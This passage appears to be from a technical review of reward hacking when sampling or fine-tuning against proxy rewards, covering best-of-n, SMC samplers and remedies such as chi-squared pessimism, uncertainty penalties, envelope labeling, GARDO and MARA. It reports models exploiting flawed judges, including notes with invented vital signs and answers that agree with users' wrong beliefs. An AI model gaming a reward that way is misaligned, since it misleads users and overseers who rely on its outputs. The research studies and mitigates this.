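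Best-of-Poisson behaved like best-of-n here too. Every curve used the same pool of responses and the same scores, so a failed training run of the language model cannot explain the declines. The late recoveries are less certain because the far end of each curve depends on a handful of responses per prompt. At n = 1,000, the selected response ranks about 13th out of 12,600 on average.

Both text experiments replace the raw score with its rank, which changes the target distribution. They show that sampling from a close approximation to one exact tilt hacks a learned proxy, but not what would happen with the same proxy in KL-regularized fine-tuning on raw scores.

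### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison of sampling with training is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which applied best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning to GPT-3-family language models, using the same proxy reward models for both. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on its preference labels.

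The experimenters described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall as divergence grows, but the reinforcement learning curve does so more slowly. By these formulas, best-of-n falls back to the starting model's gold score at 4 times the divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at e², or about 7.4, times. The best-of-n formula, fitted on samples of up to 1,000 responses, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

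The different curves can't refute the equivalence between sampling and fine-tuning, because neither method targeted the tilted distribution of the raw score. Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, and the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, except in one set of experiments.

The similar relationship between proxy and gold scores doesn't confirm the equivalence either, because any two methods that exploit the same proxy might produce roughly similar curves, even if they approach different distributions. Reinforcement learning also started with a larger gap between the two scores and then reached a higher gold peak.

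At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but their gold score was no better. The penalty acted much like stopping training early.

The shortfall identity implies that if two models have the same divergence from the base model, the one with the higher proxy reward is closer to p* at any β. The penalized runs had less optimizer error in this sense, but that would not have benefited the people whose preferences the gold model represented. This is some of the best evidence that the proxy was the main problem for these language models. But it comes from a single size of model and proxy, and the paper warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

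### What diffusion experiments have tested

No published study of images seems to keep the tilted target fixed, bring a sampler close to it, and track human or held-out ratings as the sampler gets closer. The DAS experiments varied the number of particles but did not establish how close the sampler came to its target. Several other studies meet some of these conditions.

In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) steered Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ImageReward at fixed strengths from 1 to 20. They used four particles and scored the images with separate evaluators on three benchmarks that test how well images match their prompts.

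| λ | Average benchmark score | Starting particles with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1 | 2.59 |
| 2.5 | 54.3 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 54.2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 54.0 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 1.06 |

A twentyfold increase in λ made almost no difference to the scores, but this offers little reassurance because four particles cannot follow such a strong tilt. Each selection among four particles can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most four. The sampler resampled twice and then returned the top-scoring image, so the total factor was at most 64. An exact tilt with λ = 20 changes the odds between two images by a factor of 64 when their rewards differ by only 0.21, so most of the increase in λ could not affect the sampler's output.

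Gourabathina and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts λ to reach a chosen average reward. Its score on GenEval, one of the benchmarks, kept improving as they increased the computation from 4 to 64 particles. But when they raised the target reward from 1 to 1.5 with four particles, all three benchmark scores fell, one from 50.7 to 46.1.

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) varied both the temperature and the number of particles. Lower temperatures raised the target reward, but very low ones reduced ImageReward, agreement with the prompt and variety. The number of particles had little effect. This is what we would expect if the target distribution caused the damage, but the method uses its sampler only to produce training data for a model it keeps updating, so training error could also have contributed.

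Studies of search find reward hacking without any training, though they do not sample from the reward-tilted distribution. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports that searching too hard for a high aesthetic score lowers a measure of agreement with the prompt, and that searching too hard for agreement lowers the aesthetic score. Su and colleagues compared several particle methods with best-of-n at the same number of denoising steps. All the particle methods scored lower than best-of-n on HPSv2, which was not used for steering.

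In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) generated many image drafts with little compute, selected the best one, and finished it at full quality. Selecting by a score raised that score by 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. They suspect that ImageReward is especially easy to over-optimize. The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because ImageReward started from a low value, so a modest gain in points is a large percentage increase.

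Fewer experiments include human ratings. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports that people preferred its images to those from other search methods with the same amount of compute. The method starts with many noise seeds and drops the unpromising ones. It searches for high rewards, so it has no fixed temperature at which to compare it with a fine-tuned model.

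### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test is feasible at moderate temperatures. An experimenter could generate 100,000 images from the base model for each of 20 prompts, score them all with the proxy, and resample each prompt's images with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This closely approximates the tilted distribution without look-ahead estimates or gradients. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the 100,000 images for each prompt are equivalent to about 1,800 independent draws from the tilted distribution at β = σ/2. At one second per image, a single processor would take 23 days to generate all 2 million images.

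The next step is to fine-tune the same base model with the same proxy and β, keeping the original model as the reference throughout, and to repeat the training with several seeds. The comparison also needs an SMC sampler with complete weights, run at the same β with 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 particles. Each sampler run should contribute only one final image, drawn by weight. People would then rate images from every group without knowing which group they came from.

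| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Ratings of the reweighted bank fall as β falls | The proxy reward |
| The bank's images stay good but the fine-tuned model's are worse | Training error |
| SMC images start out worse than the bank's and improve with more particles | Sampler error |
| SMC images start out better than the bank's and get worse with more particles | The proxy reward, which sampler error had partly hidden |

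Comparing ratings at equal proxy scores would make the test sharper. Under an exact tilt, images with the same prompt and score have the same average true reward at every temperature. Suppose that, for one prompt, images with an aesthetic score of 6.5 get an average human rating of 7 out of 10 when they come from the base model and 4 when they come from the fine-tuned model. No exact tilt could produce that gap. A researcher could therefore detect this kind of optimizer error without matching the strength of the two methods, as long as their scores overlap.

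The bank cannot show what happens under very strong optimization. At β = σ/3, its 100,000 images are equivalent to only about 12 independent draws, and it probably doesn't contain any exploit that appears once in a million images. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that the number of particles SMC needs can also grow exponentially with the divergence between its starting distribution and its target.

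The sampler from Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, is a better candidate for that range. It stores earlier denoising paths in a tree and passes the rewards of finished images back to the noisy states that led to them, so later runs can use better look-ahead values. Jain and colleagues prove that its output approaches the tilted distribution as the number of runs grows, if the reward is bounded. The experiment would need this version, not their greedy variant, which searches for high-scoring images. Nobody can check the result against a bank at such low temperatures, so a second sampler of a different kind should reach the same reward distribution before anyone treats either as exact.

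## What reduces exploitation if better sampling does not?

Four choices determine the tilted distribution: the base model, the proxy reward, the temperature and the use of KL divergence as the penalty. Adding particles to an SMC sampler, or tempering it, changes none of them. A remedy that still works under perfect optimization has to change at least one of them. Most such remedies also need information that the proxy doesn't contain, such as expert labels or scores from a second reward model, and that information can be wrong too.

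### Choosing the temperature

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, keeps the faulty reward and finds the optimization strength that maximizes the expected true reward. For an exact tilt, this is where the covariance of the true and proxy rewards falls to zero. The method starts with base-model outputs that have both true and proxy scores. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile, computes the slope of the expected true reward at a trial strength, and adjusts the strength until the slope is zero. It needs only one set of labels because it can reweight the same outputs for each strength.

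For best-of-n, the slope is zero when

∫ v(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where v(u) is the true reward at percentile u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier synthetic case, where the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the average true reward of best-of-n is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). This peaks at n = √156, so the method recommends about 12 samples.

The paper states the zero-covariance condition for soft best-of-n using the covariance over all outputs. That is right for an exact tilt, but with finite n the correct covariance is the one within each batch of n candidates, which the published algorithm uses.

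In the earlier experiments with trained proxies, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak true reward without the later decline.

An exact sampler can use the tuned λ directly, as long as it tilts by the same percentiles. But tuning λ can only find the best tilted distribution. In the example with dull, good and defective pictures, 10% of the pictures are defective even under the best tilt.

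The labeled sample also has to include outputs that the proxy overrates. In that example, a sample of 500 labeled base-model pictures often contains no defective ones. The proxy's scores then agree with every label, the estimated covariance is positive at every λ, and the method selects the strongest available tilt, which produces almost only defective pictures. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting labels from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge. HedgeTune then finds the best λ according to the judge, so it doesn't correct errors the judge shares with the proxy. Because the true reward can change direction more than once, a developer should plot the whole estimated curve instead of stopping at the first zero.

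### Changing the penalty

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the chi-squared penalty without any training, in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It samples from

q(x) = p0(x) · max( 0, (r(x) − c)/β ),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula comes from maximizing E_q[r] − (β/2) · (C − 1), where C is the coverage coefficient. At the optimum, r(x) − β · q(x)/p0(x) has the same value c for every output that keeps some probability. The factor q/p0 therefore grows in a straight line with the reward, where a KL tilt grows exponentially, and outputs that score below c disappear.

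The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model and find the c for which max(0, (r − c)/β) averages 1 over them.
2. Draw N more outputs and accept each with probability max(0, r − c)/(r_max − c). Return the first one accepted.
3. If none is accepted, return one further draw from the base model.

If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, accepting a sample takes at most 1 + r_max/β tries on average, whereas rejection sampling from a KL tilt can take up to exp(r_max/β).

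The three-outcome example shows how much the shape of the penalty can matter:

| Target | Good | Defective | Average true reward | Tries per accepted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL tilt at its best (λ = 2.84) | 59% | 10% | 0.485 | 101 |
| Chi-squared at its best (β = 0.101) | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 20 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 89% | 11% | 0.78 | 109 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.001 | 0% | 100% | −1 | 1,000 |

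At β = 0.101, c is zero, so dull pictures get zero probability. A defective picture gets only twice the boost of a good one, because its score is twice as high. This example favors the chi-squared penalty, since the defective picture's score is not much higher than the good one's. The penalty still leads to hacking if β is too small.

In best-of-n, the number of samples sets both the amount of computation and the optimization pressure. Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall from a better distribution, up to constants, by a term that shrinks like C/N plus √(N · ε²), where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error under the base model. With ε = 0.01, the second term rises from 0.1 at 100 samples to 1 at 10,000. InferenceTimePessimism separates the two roles. β fixes the target and N determines only how closely the sampler approaches it, so once N is large enough, the bound is

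√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β,

again up to constants, and N no longer appears. With the ideal β, all three terms have the size of the first, which matches the best that any procedure can guarantee.

This guarantee only puts a lower bound on quality. According to the paper, quality may still fall as N grows if it starts above that bound. In the last row of the table, a run with ten samples would usually accept none of them and return an ordinary base-model picture, while a very long run would return a defective one.

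The experimenters tested the method on GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, using answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. They gave both methods a budget of 8,192 samples. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
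| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The method helped most with the weakest reward model, but mainly by preventing a loss, and its gain over the base model there was smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.94. The comparison with best-of-n also favors the method, because the table uses its best β while best-of-n always ran with all 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences across their tasks are not statistically significant. They suspect that well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal when answers are scored as right or wrong.

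An exact sampler can use the chi-squared target, since the algorithm is itself a rejection sampler. Choosing β is harder because the ideal value depends on C and ε. Both are unknown, so in practice a developer again needs true-reward labels. A developer who underestimates the proxy's error will choose too small a β and get more reward hacking.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

A chi-squared penalty restrains every rare output, whether or not the proxy scores it correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this too conservative and instead subtract a penalty from each response's score. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to GSM8K training questions. They use the squared prediction error as the penalty, because a response with a large error is probably unlike those the network was trained on. They then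 ran best-of-n on Llama-3.2-3B with the reduced scores. Each cell below gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best. In the examples that Yu and colleagues show, the reward model gave higher scores to long explanations that reached a wrong answer, while the penalty favored familiar, correctly formatted solutions. So the penalty is also a proxy for quality. It favors typical responses and would mislead wherever the best answer is unusual. With trainable embeddings, a predictor with about half the prediction error scored 80.2% at 512 samples, compared with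 82.2% for the less accurate version, apparently because it had also become good at predicting the features of strange responses.

How large should the deduction be? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer for a reward model that gives each output a range of possible scores. An imaginary adversary may replace that range with a worse one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The worst-case reward is then −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)]. If the possible scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals

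μ − σ²/(2β).

Averaging exp(r/β) over the same uncertainty, as the Bayesian reading of p* would suggest, gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β) instead. The plus sign means that outputs score higher when their rewards are more uncertain.

With the minus sign, lowering the temperature also increases the deduction for uncertainty. If one output's score is uncertain, with standard deviation σ, and another's is certain but lower by Δ, tilting at strength λ multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(λΔ − λ²σ²/2). This factor is at most exp(Δ²/(2σ²)) at any temperature, or about 1.65 when Δ and σ are both 1.

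Suppose that only the defective pictures in the three-outcome example have uncertain scores, with σ = 1. At λ = 4, the deduction for uncertainty lowers their effective reward from 2 to 0, and the average true reward rises from 0.26 to 0.86. If the reward model's estimate of σ is half the correct value, the average rises only to 0.75. If the estimate is zero, nothing is deducted and the average stays at 0.26.

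The last case is a realistic danger. Developers often estimate σ by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Models trained on similar data may all overrate the same exploit, so their disagreement is small where a large deduction is needed. Small groups also give noisy estimates. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five models at about 71%. An exact sampler can use the reduced reward with no other change, but it will still favor any exploit that the uncertainty estimate misses.

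Another approach makes the reward model itself pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n picks, relative to reference responses, while still predicting the human choices in its training data. On a summarization task, this raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Their guarantee applies only to policies whose responses the preference data cover. If an exploit is too rare to appear among the n samples during fine-tuning, it keeps its high score, and sampling with a stronger tilt could still produce it.

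### Labeling the outputs that the tilt will favor

Expert labels are expensive, so it matters which outputs receive them. The proxy already scores most ordinary base-model outputs correctly, so labeling them reveals few errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which directs the labels to outputs that an optimized model might produce. The developer labels those outputs and repairs the proxy before optimizing against it.

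The method follows from a bound on the loss from using the wrong reward. The bound multiplies the remaining error on the labeled distribution by a coverage factor, which is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any plausible tilt to its probability of being chosen for labeling. The method minimizes this factor by choosing outputs for labeling in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible tilt gives them.

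"Plausible" here means that the true reward stays close to the proxy. Let s be an output's probability under the model tilted by the unrepaired proxy, and suppose that a correction can change the difference between two rewards by at most S. The highest probability that any correction could give the output is then

s / ( s + (1 − s) · exp(−λS) ).

(The paper also limits the variance of the correction, which lowers this value for some outputs of moderate probability.) With λS = 4, three outputs with tilted probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% get 45%, 38% and 16% of the labels. A program can draw outputs in these proportions by sampling from the tilted model and accepting rarer outputs with higher probability.

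In one test, the base model, Qwen3-4B, wrote medical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a larger model judged how complete each note was. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, even invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for physicians, labeled only eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions using those labels. The experimenters then trained the note-writer against the revised judge.

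| Source of the eight labeled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In their other experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the tilt could be computed exactly, without approximate training or sampling. The judge favored agreement with the user, so the exact tilt at λ = 4 raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Repairing the reward with 256 labels on base-model answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting all 116 possible labels took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. Since every tilt was exact, the improvement came entirely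 from the repaired reward.

An exact sampler can use a repaired reward in place of the old one. It can also help find the outputs that need labels, because its samples show what the optimum contains before anyone trains a model. For images, the rule may reduce to labeling samples from the planned tilt. This happens if every output has a tilted probability far below exp(−λS), because the acceptance rates are then nearly equal and the envelope is almost the same as the tilted distribution.

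Errors in the labels carry over to the repaired judge. If an expert approves a note with an invented blood pressure reading, the judge will go on rewarding such notes. Developers also usually can't verify that the true reward is close to the proxy. If an error is larger than S allows, the tilt by the true reward may favor outputs that the envelope seldom selects.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

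GARDO, a training method for image models by He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty selectively. They trace reward hacking to pairs of images that the proxy reward ranks in the wrong order, so they conclude that only images with spurious rewards need a penalty.

To find such images, GARDO computes the share of the batch that each image beats on the proxy, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other reward models, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but an average of only 25% on the others gets a suspicion score of 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. It also periodically resets the reference model and gives extra credit to high-reward images that look unlike the rest of their group.

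The experimenters trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the proxy, which checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, position and color. These are the results after 2,000 training steps:

| Model | GenEval (target) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
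| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the unpenalized model's target score with far less damage. But its HPSv3 and PickScore values were slightly below the base model's, and the ordinary KL penalty scored higher on both, though lower on the target. The paper also reports gains on two other "unseen" measures, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, but GARDO uses those models to choose which images to penalize, so the gains are weak evidence. In a separate run that rewarded legible text, continuing training from step 600 to step 1,400 raised text accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51, so exploitation had slowed but probably not stopped.

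Relaxing the penalty helped the model learn things that the base model could rarely do. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 1% for the base model and 9% for a model with a strong KL penalty on every image.

An exact sampler could not use GARDO's objective directly. Even if the set of suspicious images were fixed, all other images would have no penalty, so nothing would stop the optimum from concentrating their probability on the few with the highest reward. In practice, the suspicious set changes with every batch and the reference model also changes, so there is no single tilted distribution to sample from. A sampler could still use the suspicion score, computed by comparing each image with a fixed bank of images. Subtracting a multiple of this score from the reward would define an ordinary tilt with a different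 reward.

The gate depends on the two auxiliary models being right when the proxy is wrong. If all three give over-saturated colors high scores, an over-saturated image looks trustworthy and avoids the penalty. The gate might also discourage the model from producing what the user requested. For example, a faithful picture of a muddy abstract painting would get a low aesthetic score.

### Giving good outputs equal probability

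GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward to preserve variety. Their method, MARA, picks one good output z that is common under the base model and uses it as an anchor. Every other good output x then gets the reward

r(z) + β · ln( p0(z)/p0(x) ).

Multiplying p0(x) by the exponential of this reward over β gives p0(z) · exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every x. All good outputs are therefore equally likely under the new optimum, however rare they were in the base model. In the earlier task of picking 1 or 2 at random, if the base model picks 1 70% of the time, the new optimum picks each number 50% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

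An exact sampler can use MARA's target if it can compute p0(x), the base model's probability of x. This is easy for a finished text but hard for an image from a diffusion model. MARA also does not remove all optimizer error. At low β, training could still lose one of two equally good answers by accident.

MARA can't correct a wrong reward, because it uses the proxy reward to determine which outputs count as good. It may also make the damage worse. Suppose 1,000 possible answers pass a faulty check and ten of them are bad, but the base model gives those ten only 0.01% of the total probability of passing answers. If all passing answers receive the same reward, ordinary tilting keeps the bad answers' share at 0.01%. MARA gives all 1,000 answers the same probability, which raises that share to 1%.
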